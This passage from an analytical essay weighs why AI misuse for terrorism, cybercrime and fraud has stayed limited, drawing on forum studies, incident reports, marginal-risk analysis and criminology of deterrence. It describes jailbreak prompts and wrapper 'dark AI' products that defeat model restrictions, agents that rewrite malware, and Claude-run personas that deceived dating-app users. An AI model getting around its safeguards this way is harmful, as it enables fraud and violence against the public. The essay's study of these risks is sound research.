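| 1% are competent | 10 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10% are competent and all of them try | 100 | 1 | 63% |
| Only a third of the 90 newcomers use the model | 40 | 0.4 | 33% |
| Of those who use it, only a fifth go through with an attack | 16 | 0.16 | 15% |

The same improvement in the model could therefore make attacks ten times as frequent or only 1.6 times as frequent, depending on how the newcomers behave. One reason to expect less than a tenfold increase is that people who could not be bothered to learn a skill may not bother to carry out a long plan either. Amodei accepts part of this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that most individual attackers are disturbed and unpredictable, and that he would bet against biological attacks happening the moment they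 become widely possible. But he worries that small chances add up across millions of people and several years. In the example, the chance of at least one success over five years is about 40% at the start and 55% in the last row.

The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, summarises the sceptical reply as "People Don't Do Things". On this view, people who seriously try to cause mass harm are rare and mostly bad at it, or the world would already look very different. Zvi largely accepts this but argues that the damage from such attacks follows a power law, meaning that a few enormous events can account for most of the total harm. A low number of attempts is therefore less reassuring than it would be for burglary, because the first successful attack could cause a pandemic.

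This objection seems right in principle about biological weapons. Its importance in practice depends on how much competence models supply, which the earlier evidence doesn't settle for the models of late 2026, and on how many people are motivated, which nobody knows. If there are ten such people instead of 1,000, even a tenfold rise in competence means about one capable attacker in the world.

### What terrorist groups do with AI

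Most researchers have thought that jihadist groups adopted AI slowly and mainly for propaganda. Broekaert and Clarke's study of Islamic State's online supporters mostly fits this view. The supporters began making AI-generated images around 2023 and later made news bulletins with artificial presenters. In June 2025 the magazine of the group's Afghan branch declared using AI a religious duty for every Muslim, then retracted the claim. The magazine's suggested uses for AI included generating ideas for a modest fashion business.

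Some supporters also discussed code for drones, explosives and cyberattacks. Broekaert and Clarke found no proof that any of this had led to an attack, but they do not find this very comforting, because governments rarely publish the details of foiled plots and terrorists' early experiments with a technology are often clumsy. Islamic State adapted small commercial drones, a threat that was once easy to dismiss because analysts imagined terrorists trying to copy American military aircraft.

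The strongest evidence against the prevailing view comes from Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University, who conducted 57 interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members in north-east Nigeria. They told her both of the group's main factions had set up AI units, which put commanders' questions to chatbots and passed the answers back. Foreign jihadists had visited the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train them, with laptops and follow-up support. According to HSToday, the former members described using AI to identify captured weapons, improve bombs and review failed attacks. One said the group had learned from AI to send 20 fighters on some missions where it had once sent 200 and lost 60.

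The two studies may disagree largely because they looked in different places. Broekaert and Clarke searched the open channels of Islamic State's main chat server, where propaganda is easy to find but a unit in a Nigerian camp would be almost invisible. Juelich spoke to people who had been in the camps, so her study is better evidence that an organised group used AI in its operations, and its main finding is hard to dismiss.

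It is much weaker evidence that AI made the group more dangerous. Juelich does not claim to have measured the improvement, or that AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. The interviewees' accounts of bigger explosions and better tactics are recollections, and the foreign trainers who brought laptops may also have brought experience of war. The group also didn't need a language model to think of sending fewer fighters on a mission. Boko Haram had killed large numbers of people for years before chatbots existed, so even a real improvement would be hard to see in the number of deaths.

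Breaking Defense argues that such help with conventional weapons is the more likely danger, since incompetence and poor logistics are major reasons why terrorist attacks fail. It compares the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168 people, with the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013, which killed five by its count, and attributes the gap largely to knowledge and planning. The bombings also differed in their targets and materials, so the comparison cannot show how much knowledge alone contributed. The Oklahoma City bombers learned what they needed from military training, manuals and a novel. That knowledge was available to anyone patient enough to find it, but AI could still matter by helping less patient people find it.

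### Attackers who asked a chatbot

Several individual attackers are known to have consulted chatbots. To tell whether this changed what happened, we would need to know what the attacker learned, whether he could easily have learned it elsewhere, and whether it affected the harm. Investigators usually publish something about the questions the attacker asked, but very little about these three points.

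On 1 January 2025 a soldier in the US Army's special forces blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. According to Breaking Defense, law enforcement described this as the first known case of someone using ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. The soldier shot himself just before the explosion, which caused only minor injuries to others. He had asked ChatGPT about explosives and fireworks, but he had military training, and the information was available elsewhere. ChatGPT probably saved him some searching and made no difference to the outcome, though nobody knows whether he would have given up if planning had taken longer.

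The Palm Springs case is harder to judge. In May 2025 a man detonated a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in the Californian city, killing himself and injuring four other people. Prosecutors said that he had used an AI chat program to research explosives, and they charged another man with supplying him with large amounts of a chemical used in the bomb. The supply of the chemical looks more important to the outcome than the chatbot, which could not have provided materials. But the bomber was a civilian and the explosion was powerful, so the chatbot may have made the attack worse. The public record does not show whether its answers improved the device, or by how much.

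Black Eagle Group's *Intelligence Brief // THREAT-INTEL-2026-004* counts three American cases between January and June 2025 in which bomb makers had consulted AI. The brief comes from an anonymous website, so it is a weak source, but the number is plausible. Because so many people consult chatbots, we should expect attackers to do so too, and a rising count would not by itself show that AI was causing attacks.

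Other cases involve little or no technical help. Police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State supporter in April 2025. His ChatGPT logs contained violent fantasies and questions about explosives, but investigators found no imminent plot. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) describes a 16-year-old in Finland who wrote a manifesto with ChatGPT's help in 2025 before stabbing classmates. He could have written a manifesto and carried out the stabbing without a chatbot.

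The experts DW interviewed disagree about how much this matters. Rueben Dass, a terrorism researcher in Singapore, expects many more attacks to involve AI, but does not expect AI to make attacks more successful or much more common. Adam Hadley, who runs the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism, replies that a chatbot can act as a coach and take people further than a manual would. His organisation sent over 2,300 requests based on real terrorist cases to 27 models and judged 32% of the answers usable. This shows that advice is easy to get, but not that people who get it do more harm. Hadley also concedes that a determined person will eventually find most information anyway.

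Chatbots could also affect motive, which the scarcity argument treats as fixed. Emily Klein, who studies online extremism at the organisation Moonshot, told DW that there isn't necessarily evidence of AI creating more terrorists, but she thinks it can speed people towards violence by validating their grievances. This resembles Wortley's point that situations can provoke a crime as well as permit it. If she is right, a chatbot could increase the number of people who want to use weapons even if it refuses every question about them.

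Some of these attackers left evidence with a company that could have acted on it. OpenAI had flagged an 18-year-old's violent chats before a mass school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026, and the province plans to sue the company for failing to report them. An attacker who confides in a hosted chatbot may give investigators more useful information than he gets from the chatbot.

### Crimes with no shortage of offenders

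A shortage of willing offenders cannot explain why cybercrime and fraud have not become catastrophic. The hacking incidents and scam networks described earlier show that there are plenty, many of them organised. Offenders need only want money and not care much who loses it, and they do not need to want anyone dead.

Most attackers have no reason to cause the greatest possible damage. A ransomware gang wants a victim who can pay, and wrecking thousands of companies at once would attract governments' attention without bringing in thousands of ransoms. Terrorists want destruction, but nobody has yet confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. The scarcity of people with both the skill and the motive can therefore still help explain why large destructive cyberattacks are rare. For theft and fraud, where the offender benefits directly from a larger haul, the explanation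 has to come from the targets.

#### More flaws, and more exploited flaws

One of the targets' main defences is patching, or installing updates that fix software flaws. AI can help both attackers and defenders find these flaws, so the number that need fixing may grow. For illustration, if researchers recorded 50,000 flaws one year and 100,000 the next, and attackers exploited 1.4% of them in both years, the number exploited would rise from 700 to 1,400.

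Although the share stays steady, the number of exploited flaws doubles from 700 to 1,400. Each organisation would also have twice as many recorded flaws to sort through, and could not know in advance which few would matter.

The number of exploited flaws is an imperfect measure of harm because attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands. Defenders may also have found some of the recorded flaws first, and a flaw is of little use to attackers once everyone has patched it. But any count leaves out exploitation that nobody noticed, and attackers have had little time to exploit the newest flaws.

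Speed is the main difficulty for defenders. Golden Gate Institute points out that companies have to test an update before installing it everywhere, because a faulty one can shut down their business, as an update from the security company CrowdStrike did to many firms in July 2024. Attackers, by contrast, can simply discard whatever fails. They can also choose the slowest defenders, so fast patching on average does not protect everyone. This fits the British cyber agency's observation that the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 exploited already known weaknesses.

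Well-run organisations have other defences that work better as attackers become more active. If a gang sends a deceptive email to 200 employees instead of five, someone is more likely to report it, and the administrator can block the message for everybody. A spy agency that uses a secret software flaw too often risks revealing it to the software's maker. AI makes each extra attempt easier, but more attempts still raise the risk of being noticed. The natural response is to spread the attempts over more organisations, which works as long as the victims do not share what they have learned.

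#### Turning stolen data into money

A thief earns nothing from a break-in until someone pays. A fraudster needs bank accounts that can receive victims' money and pass it on before the bank's checks stop the payment. Suppose a gang can persuade 100 people a month to send money, but has enough accounts to collect from only 20. If a model helps the gang persuade 300, its income won't rise until it finds more accounts. The gang may lose money if the extra payments bring the accounts to the bank's attention sooner.

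Stolen data is also hard to turn into money. Card numbers lose their value when banks cancel the cards, and a thief with a million identity records has to find buyers for them. Even the Binance thieves, who stole money directly, lost about 40% of it when other companies froze the funds. They still got away with more than any earlier crypto thieves had, so the difficulty of moving the money reduced the loss but didn't prevent a very large one.

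Extortion avoids much of this difficulty, which helps explain its appeal. Groups such as ShinyHunters do not have to find a buyer for stolen records if the victim will pay to keep them private. They are then limited by how many victims are willing and able to pay, and by how long negotiations take. AI can help with negotiation too, so these limits may be weaker than the banks' control over payments. There is little public data on how many frauds fail at the payment stage, so it is hard to say how much of the protection comes from that stage.

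Some criminals also hold back because they fear retaliation. Golden Gate Institute describes a ransomware gang that apologised after an affiliate attacked a children's hospital. The apology may have been partly for show, but the gang evidently thought some victims weren't worth the trouble. Fear of retaliation works best on established gangs, which have an income to protect. It is less likely to deter someone who expects to die in the attack, or perhaps teenagers who don't expect to be caught. If AI spreads professional criminals' competence to such people, some competent attackers will have much less to lose.

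### States that could attack but usually hold back

Governments are a separate case because motive and competence are common among them. Many have enemies whose power grids or banks they might like to damage, and some have had the means for years. One expert quoted by Golden Gate Institute says that well-resourced states can already attack infrastructure cheaply without AI, and that they are usually limited by a lack of intelligence about the target rather than by technical ability. If so, making hacking easier would add little to the harm they do.

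States hold back mostly for strategic reasons. Another expert describes a "Glass house" effect, in which every country is vulnerable and none wants to attack first. Attacks can also bring sanctions, and a threat may be more useful than carrying it out. A failed operation can expose an agent or a method that took years to acquire. States still spy, which they treat as much less provocative than destruction. The Russian-speaking group described earlier mainly stole information. But restraint can fail, as NotPetya, the most damaging cyberattack on record, shows. The American and British governments blamed it on Russia's military, which was already in conflict with Ukraine.

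Strategic restraint can also disappear quickly. In an open war a government has less to fear from retaliation, because its enemy is already attacking it. Golden Gate Institute's experts also note that many small countries cannot match even today's criminal gangs, and that AI could change this. A small government with few computer networks of its own would have less to lose if its target retaliated with cyberattacks.

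## Substitutes: when older tools already do the job

An attacker with a motive, enough skill and a reachable target still has to choose a tool, and an AI model may not be the best one. Non-AI substitutes include photo editors, phishing kits (ready-made copies of login pages) and scripts from forums.

Older tools can make AI matter less in two ways. Fraudsters may ignore an AI model because a cheap kit already works well enough, which keeps AI-assisted attacks rare. Or they may use the model every day but steal no more than the kit would have allowed, in which case AI-assisted attacks can become common without increasing the harm.

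Neither possibility explains on its own why catastrophes are rare. The NotPetya attackers caused a disaster without a language model, so something other than a lack of tools must usually prevent disasters. Substitutes can only explain why AI might not make disasters more common.

### Marginal risk

A method for taking substitutes into account comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They were writing about open-weight models, and defined marginal risk as the extra risk of intentional misuse that such models create beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. In simple terms:

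marginal risk = expected harm with the model available − expected harm with existing tools only

Kapoor and colleagues' test has six steps. The analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the harm they already do, and describes the defences already in place. The analyst then gives evidence that models add to the harm despite those defences, estimates how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete.

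They also assessed the marginal risk in two cases themselves. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged it low as of February 2024, because attackers had long used fuzzers, programs that feed software unexpected input until it breaks, and defenders could use the new models too. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they judged the marginal risk considerable. People had made such images in Photoshop for years, and one Telegram bot had used older techniques to make over 100,000. But once someone had adapted an open image model to depict a particular person, anybody could use it, including people who couldn't edit photos well enough to use Photoshop instead.

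The finding about software flaws is now out of date. It was based on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. By 2026, the Chinese-speaking group described earlier was using agents to form hypotheses about unknown flaws and write code to exploit them, which a fuzzer does not do.

Comparing models with existing tools is still a sound method, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says most evaluations still don't do this systematically. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) also says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add beyond the risk from closed ones.

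The answer also depends on which existing tools the new model is compared with. If ten successive models each raise the expected harm by 10% over the one before, each looks fairly harmless, but together they multiply the harm by 2.6. Comparing a new model with the last one may be reasonable for a company deciding whether to release it, but measuring what AI as a whole has added requires a comparison with tools that are not AI models.

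### A study of cybercrime forums

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether criminals prefer older tools. Its title refers to two possible futures. In a "Stand-Alone Complex", AI agents would do the work of a whole criminal gang for one person. In "vibercrime", AI would help with coding and routine tasks but leave the criminal economy much as it was.

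The researchers used CrimeBB, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years of forums and chat channels. They searched it for terms such as "LLM", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (asking a model for code in plain language without paying much attention to how the code works). They kept the 97,895 threads dated from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to 10 December 2025.

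Hughes and colleagues read 3,203 of these threads closely. They picked 300 at random across forums and dates, and another 300 across topics that a statistical model had identified. They used a small language model to select the other 2,603, which seemed to concern vibe coding. Those threads were longer and more detailed, but the researchers found that on their own they gave a "wholly misleading" picture, because other uses of AI were far more common in the random samples. One of the researchers also went through more than 20,000 other discussions.

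The computer-generated counts are less useful than reading the threads. The language model labelled 97.3% of the threads "other", but the search terms included words as broad as "model" and "prompt", so that figure does not measure how many criminals ignored AI. The statistical model found no AI topic with more than 100 threads in any month. But in a test on boards devoted to AI, it failed to place 44% of the threads in any topic, so the true numbers are probably higher.

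#### Why beginners preferred ready-made scripts

Most of these criminals did not need a model to write their code because somebody had already written it. Working scripts, exploits and website templates circulate on the forums, where their makers sell them at first and often give them away once they become less effective. A beginner can run these scripts immediately, while a model may produce code that fails for reasons they do not understand. Up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues found no serious malware for sale with a language model built in, and no credible account of a forum user finding a new software flaw with a model.

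Skilled users got more out of the models, mostly as a replacement for web searches and cheat sheets. One had tried ten scripts for downloading email before ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. But writing such a script is an ordinary programming task, and many of the successes users described came from their day jobs and hobbies. Users said you had to know enough to spot the model's mistakes. When one posted a method for disguising malware with DeepSeek's R1 model, another replied that malware like this would take a security analyst very little time to deal with.

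Some newcomers joined forums to belong to a community of hackers as well as to learn. A model does not provide that community, and many newcomers disliked the idea of learning from a chatbot.

#### Tools that come with a service

Criminals can also buy tools that someone else maintains. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026) examines one such trade on exploit.in, a Russian-language forum, using 2,949 posts from January 2020 to August 2025. A crypter disguises malware so that antivirus programs do not recognise it. Each disguise stops working once antivirus companies learn to detect it, so sellers renew it, sometimes every day. Offers range from cheap single disguises made by a Telegram bot to custom development and salaried jobs.

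For many buyers, a model that can write a crypter is therefore a poor substitute for a crypter service. The code would soon need replacing, and the buyer would have to notice this and replace it themselves. An agent that tests and rewrites malware by itself is a much closer substitute, and the Russian-speaking spies described earlier used agents this way.

Because criminals can buy so much, writing code is a small part of running many criminal businesses. If it takes 5% of working time, a model that halves this saves 2.5% of the total, minus the time spent checking the model's code. Hughes and colleagues argue that success depends more on administration, handling customers and getting the money out than on code. Up to December 2025, they found almost no discussion of using AI agents for these jobs, even though agents could in theory have done many of them.

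*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap on Dread, one of the largest English-language dark web forums. The study collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments, running to January 2026, from nine fraud communities, and sorted the communities into six stages, from acquiring technical tools to laundering the proceeds. Talk of generative AI had spread widely through the three stages where people share tools, stolen data and techniques, but had barely reached the three where they forge identities, attack banks and launder money.

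We would expect this if AI were speeding up the parts of fraud that were already easy. About 72% of the accounts posted in only one stage, so the people who use AI to prepare frauds are mostly not the people who launder the money. The three preparation stages account for nine-tenths of the posts, but posts are evidence of talk rather than use, and launderers may be more discreet.

### "Dark AI" products

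From 2023, sellers advertised chatbots made for criminals, such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. The press and security companies gave them a lot of attention. If these chatbots had worked as advertised, beginners would have had a good reason to give up their old scripts.

On the forums, people mostly asked for free access to these products or speculated about what they might do. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence of beginners using them successfully, either to learn or to build working tools. In 2024, people who said they had developed one such product described it as "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and added that anyone could get the same results from the small open-weight model it ran on. They were closing the product, which had brought them bad publicity, so they had some reason to play it down, but critical forum members had already reached the same conclusion.

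*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) analysed more than 160 forum conversations. According to Hughes and colleagues, people were mainly trying to adopt mainstream models or get around their restrictions, and had very little success with custom-made criminal ones. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*, which covers a study Dupont co-wrote, reports that WormGPT accounted for 26% of product mentions and FraudGPT for 18%. Many products only passed the customer's questions to a mainstream model with a prompt designed to defeat its restrictions. Buyers complained about poor quality and worried that sellers were recording what they typed.

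Adverts for criminal chatbots can give a misleading impression of how much people use them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found that most listings about language models on three underground forums promoted products like WormGPT. A researcher who counted only listings would conclude that these products were widely used.

Discussion of Dark AI declined after early 2024, as users turned to jailbreaks, prompts that get a mainstream model to ignore its restrictions. From late 2024, users complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Hughes and colleagues conclude that even guardrails people can get around add enough cost and trouble to stop many schemes from growing. Older tools probably strengthen this effect, since someone with a working script has little reason to spend days looking for a jailbreak.

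### Where AI did spread, and why it paid so little

Criminals adopted AI mainly in businesses that were already automated and earned very little from each page, message or customer. Hughes and colleagues explain this pattern with a 2021 model by Ross Anderson and colleagues, which treats criminals like the founders of small technology companies. In the model, a new technique must pass through six stages and can stall at any of them. The last column of the table applies the model to what Hughes and colleagues found up to the end of 2025.

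| Stage | Meaning | AI on the forums |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | The technology has to exist in a usable form | Chatbots and image generators were cheap and widely available |
| Barriers to entry | Newcomers need certain skills or resources | Scripts had already lowered the skill barrier, and using AI well still took skill |
| Routes to scale | A trial has to grow into a business | Users mass-produced web pages, messages and bot accounts |
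| Bottlenecks | Something limits growth | People still had to edit the output and manage accounts |
| Defenders | Someone may block the technique | Platforms banned bots, and AI companies restricted their models |
| Saturation | Competitors use up the victims or income | Earnings fell in search spam and some romance scams |

Search spammers fill websites with text, push them up Google's rankings and earn money from advertising. They used models to write blog posts in bulk, or to turn lists of local doctors into hundreds of pages. Their income per page was falling, partly because Google had begun answering questions with AI summaries and people were clicking on fewer links. Many reacted by making more pages. Some also tried to get chatbots to recommend their companies by planting mentions on sites that chatbots use as sources, such as Reddit.

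Cheaper spam need not make spammers richer. Suppose that all spam sites together can earn $10,000 a month from advertising and that each costs $100 a month to run. Spammers will keep adding sites until there are about 100, when each site only covers its costs. If AI cuts the cost to $10, they will keep adding sites until there are about 1,000. Readers then face ten times as much spam, but the spammers' total income is the same. Spammers who adopt AI early can profit until the others catch up.

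Romance scams had long relied on automation too, including packs of ready-made photos and messages. Scammers used AI to talk to more people at once, to make conversations with a few people more convincing, and to pass identity checks when setting up fake accounts. One user said he answered messages in a cloned voice and sometimes appeared on video calls with a fake face. Others doubted that many people could make money this way. One guessed that if 5,000 forum members tried to copy a successful AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail.

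AI also made work harder for some of these scammers, who complained that lonely people were turning to chatbots for romance and that potential victims had become more suspicious of automated messages. A few went back to using real people and charged more. Fraud need not saturate as quickly as search spam, though, because cheaper messages can reach victims whom nobody had approached before.

Harassment is a more worrying exception. In 2023 one forum user was already selling fake nude images of any woman for $1 each, or $75 for 90. Buyers did not need to edit photos or get around a model's restrictions. Financial saturation offers little protection here, because someone who wants to humiliate one person does not need to make a profit. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking the prices of such services to see whether guardrails are working, since stronger restrictions should make the images more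 expensive.

### What public forums can miss

Anyone can join the forums in CrimeBB, so they probably contain too many beginners and too few of the most capable criminals to be representative. Closed groups, government hackers and organised fraud gangs mostly talk elsewhere. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this, and suspect that the use of fake video and voices to defraud companies is confined to more professional operations. Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures for 2025 of over 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud and more than $893 million in losses. Even allowing for victims' guesswork, these figures suggest that a good deal of AI-aided fraud is not discussed on the forums.

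Successful users also have a reason to keep quiet, because a profitable method loses value when others copy it. Hughes and colleagues reply that useful techniques have usually produced a visible trade in tools, guides and services. If AI were transforming cybercrime, they would expect to see that trade on the forums.

This is a reasonable argument, but it is weaker for AI than for earlier criminal tools. Someone who wants an agent can subscribe to a legitimate one or download hacking software built around a model. In the forum study, when people asked for bots that could browse websites like a human, others generally told them to use the AI companies' own products, and no separate market developed. The lack of a trade in criminal AI tools could mean that such tools don't work, or that ordinary ones work well enough.

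Discussion of automated article writing peaked early and then declined. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the methods may have matured, so people no longer needed to talk about them. That is plausible, but the same could be true of other uses that people rarely discuss, so a lack of discussion doesn't necessarily mean a lack of use. The study is strong evidence about ordinary forum users up to 2025, but much weaker evidence about the few attackers able to do the most damage.

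### Coding assistants after January 2026

The paper's extension runs to 10 July 2026 and draws on an enlarged collection of 175,290 threads, from which Hughes and colleagues read a sample of 575. They found that forum users had begun adopting Claude for coding in large numbers in January, at about the same time as legitimate programmers. Many criminals now use AI, which counts against the idea that they ignore it because something else is cheaper.

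It is less clear that AI has made these users much more dangerous. They mostly wanted help with the ordinary software an illegal business needs, and beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful. Others had trouble maintaining code they did not understand. Users often posted to announce a finished AI-assisted project and complain that it made no money. Prices for software services fell and freelance work became scarce. Everyone now had coding help, so it gave little advantage.

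The University of Edinburgh press release *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* describes the 2025 findings better than the 2026 ones. It quotes the researchers telling industry "don't panic yet" and warning that the immediate danger comes from companies and individuals adopting poorly secured AI systems, which criminals could attack with little skill.

Anthropic reached a much more alarming conclusion about almost the same months. It found individuals running campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. The politically motivated hacker mentioned earlier, who used stolen API keys, listed 42 targets, mostly connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14. The hacker took about 140,000 records from one campaign-management platform, including people's political opinions, and built a search engine to expose supporters of a political movement by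 name, filling it with tens of millions of rows of stolen data.

Both findings can be right. Anthropic selected its most notable cases, while the forum researchers sampled ordinary discussions. A tool can also transform what a few people do without helping most of those who try it. A good programmer who can direct a dozen agents gains far more than a beginner who cannot tell why a script failed.

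Both accounts also describe the methods as old. OpenAI likewise observed in October 2025 that attackers were adding AI to their existing methods. One Chinese-language group used ChatGPT to polish phishing emails and write code to run widely available scanning tools. OpenAI concluded that the group mainly wanted "incremental efficiency". The emails still contained implausible contact details.

But the lack of new methods does not show that older tools are good enough substitutes for AI. An attacker who uses a familiar technique on 100 companies instead of five does more harm, even though every step was possible before. OpenAI looked mainly for new abilities, while Anthropic also considered speed and scale.

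### When a substitute stops being one

An older tool is no longer a substitute when the model is so much cheaper, faster or easier to scale that attackers can do things that weren't worth doing before. Anthropic argues that AI cuts the cost of an attack but leaves the potential gain about the same, so it becomes worth attacking victims whom criminals used to pass over.

The hacker mentioned earlier whose agents broke into about 100 companies paid roughly $50 in model fees per company. If access to a small company were worth $500 on average, it would not pay for a week of a skilled hacker's time, but it would be worth about ten times what the agents cost. An ordinary scanner is cheaper than the agents and can check thousands of sites, but it checks for weaknesses it has been programmed to detect, and a person usually has to work out what to do next.

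Speed also matters when each target needs slightly different treatment. Another hacker in Anthropic's report found a way to attack one AI company and tried it on about thirty in roughly four days, adapting it a little each time. A fixed script would have been just as fast but would have failed wherever the details differed, and a person making the changes by hand probably couldn't have covered thirty companies in that time.

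The clearest case of scale is a network of more than 20 dating apps run by a company in China. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas that ran on Claude and talked to at least 25,000 people, who had been told that everyone on the apps was human. The personas accounted for about 2.36 million messages. Matching that would take about 350 people, each typing one message a minute for eight hours every day. Criminal gangs employ people in such numbers, but they have to house, pay and supervise them. The network still had about one real person for every three personas, and these people made the video calls that convinced users the apps were genuine.

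Until about the end of 2025, the availability of older tools explained fairly well why AI had a limited effect on fraud and ordinary hacking. It still does for many low-skilled criminals, but less and less for people who can manage AI agents.

Substitutes explain much less about biological weapons. The studies described earlier suggest that a web search was a fair substitute for a chatbot on biological questions in early 2024, but not by 2026. Attackers also can't buy a ready-made script that grows a virus. Without a model's help, they would have no easy alternative, so equally good older tools cannot explain the absence of such attacks.

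## Safeguards: blocking, removing and deterring attackers

An attacker who has found no good substitute for a model may still fail to get its help, because safeguards can reduce misuse in three ways. The provider can block a request by having the model refuse it or a classifier stop it. It can remove a user by closing the account. It can also discourage people from trying at all. People often say that safeguards "deter" attackers, but criminologists usually use the word only for this third effect.

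| Effect | What the provider's records contain | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The refused request and the account that sent it | Whether the user meant harm or got the answer elsewhere |
| Removal | The ban and the user's earlier activity | What the user did next, unless the provider recognises them in a new account |
| Deterrence | Nothing | Everyone who decided not to try |

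The number of blocked requests is a poor measure of how well safeguards work, because it leaves out people who were deterred from trying. Suppose 1,000 people are tempted to misuse each of two models, and both providers block 90% of those who try. Provider A is known for calling the police, so 900 people never try. It blocks 90 of the other 100, and 10 get through. Nobody fears provider B, so all 1,000 try. It blocks 900, and 100 get through. Provider B can report ten times as many blocked attackers, even though ten times as many people misused its model.

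To detect deterrence, researchers need other evidence, such as interviews with offenders or a drop in attempts after a provider announces tougher enforcement. Such evidence is scarce for AI, so the best guide is research on ordinary crime.

### Why getting caught matters more than the sentence

The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed that research in 2013 and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. *Deterrence*, his later summary for policymakers, describes some of the most convincing studies. In Richmond, Virginia, the threat of much longer prison sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect on homicide. In Florida, offending barely changed when people turned 18 and began to face adult penalties. California's "three strikes" law had somewhat more effect. People who risked 25 years or more in prison for a third serious conviction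 had arrest rates about 20% lower than similar people who did not yet face that threat.

A mild penalty can work if it is nearly certain. In a randomised trial of people who had not paid court fines, the imminent threat of jail was a powerful incentive to pay, even though the jail terms were short. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells". Nagin takes the name as a reminder that being caught must still have some bad consequence for the offender.

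Much of the penalty for being caught can come from outside the courts. An arrested person may lose a job or the respect of friends and family, however lenient the judge is. Experience also changes how people see the risk. According to Nagin's 2013 review, as quoted in the blog Exploring the Problem Space (2022), novices think punishment is more likely than experienced offenders do, and people judge the risk partly by whether they have themselves avoided arrest.

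These studies are about police and courts, so applying them to AI accounts is only an analogy. But if people who misuse AI respond in similar ways, safeguards should deter curious beginners more than professional criminals, and each successful misuse that goes undetected should weaken deterrence.

### What a ban costs, and what a call to the police costs

A ban is only a minor setback for a user who can easily open another account. One operator whom Anthropic banned was back within days. So even if people were certain that misuse would get them banned, this would probably deter few of them. Bans should deter more people when a new account requires proof of identity that is hard to replace.

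A ban also cannot undo what a user has already made. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a surveillance system that a consultant built with Claude, apparently for Mali's state intelligence service. It monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The system ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban on the consultant's account did not affect it. Before Anthropic banned its accounts, the Yemeni rocket group had likewise built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

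Referral to the police can have far more serious consequences for a user. In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he planned to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the information to local investigators, and they arrested him. He lost his job, pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to a Korean news report (박, 2026, *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*).

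OpenAI refers few ChatGPT users to law enforcement. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reports that the company made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that it gave no baseline for the number. Even if ChatGPT had only 200 million users, which is surely too low, that would be about one referral per million users. The important figure for deterrence is the share of dangerous users whom OpenAI refers, which even OpenAI cannot know because it cannot count the people it misses.

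Detection may be much more certain for child sexual abuse material, because software can recognise known images, whereas a reviewer has to judge whether a violent message is a plan, a story or an outburst. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing messages they were given. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse cases in the first half of 2026. That is about 700 a day, compared with roughly two police referrals a day in the third quarter. One person can account for many reports, so these figures cannot be used to compare numbers of offenders.

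OpenAI is also introducing a milder penalty that it could apply more often. Constantin reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation when the user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Going by Nagin's findings, a small but nearly certain penalty could deter more people than a rare call to the police. But either response may lead people to stop confiding in the chatbot, and then nobody would be warned.

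### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

DW reports that in February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother, then five children and a teacher at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the company's handling of the shooter's account in a letter to the Canadian government. An automated system flagged the account in June 2025, and staff reviewed it. They found no "credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold for telling the police, so the company only closed the account. The shooter also used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. The company has since made its criteria more flexible, and O'Leary wrote that it would refer the first account to the police today.

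British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the province's allegation that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the police and that the company's leaders refused. No court has tested the allegation. If it is true, both the software and the reviewers detected the danger, and the failure was in deciding what to do about it.

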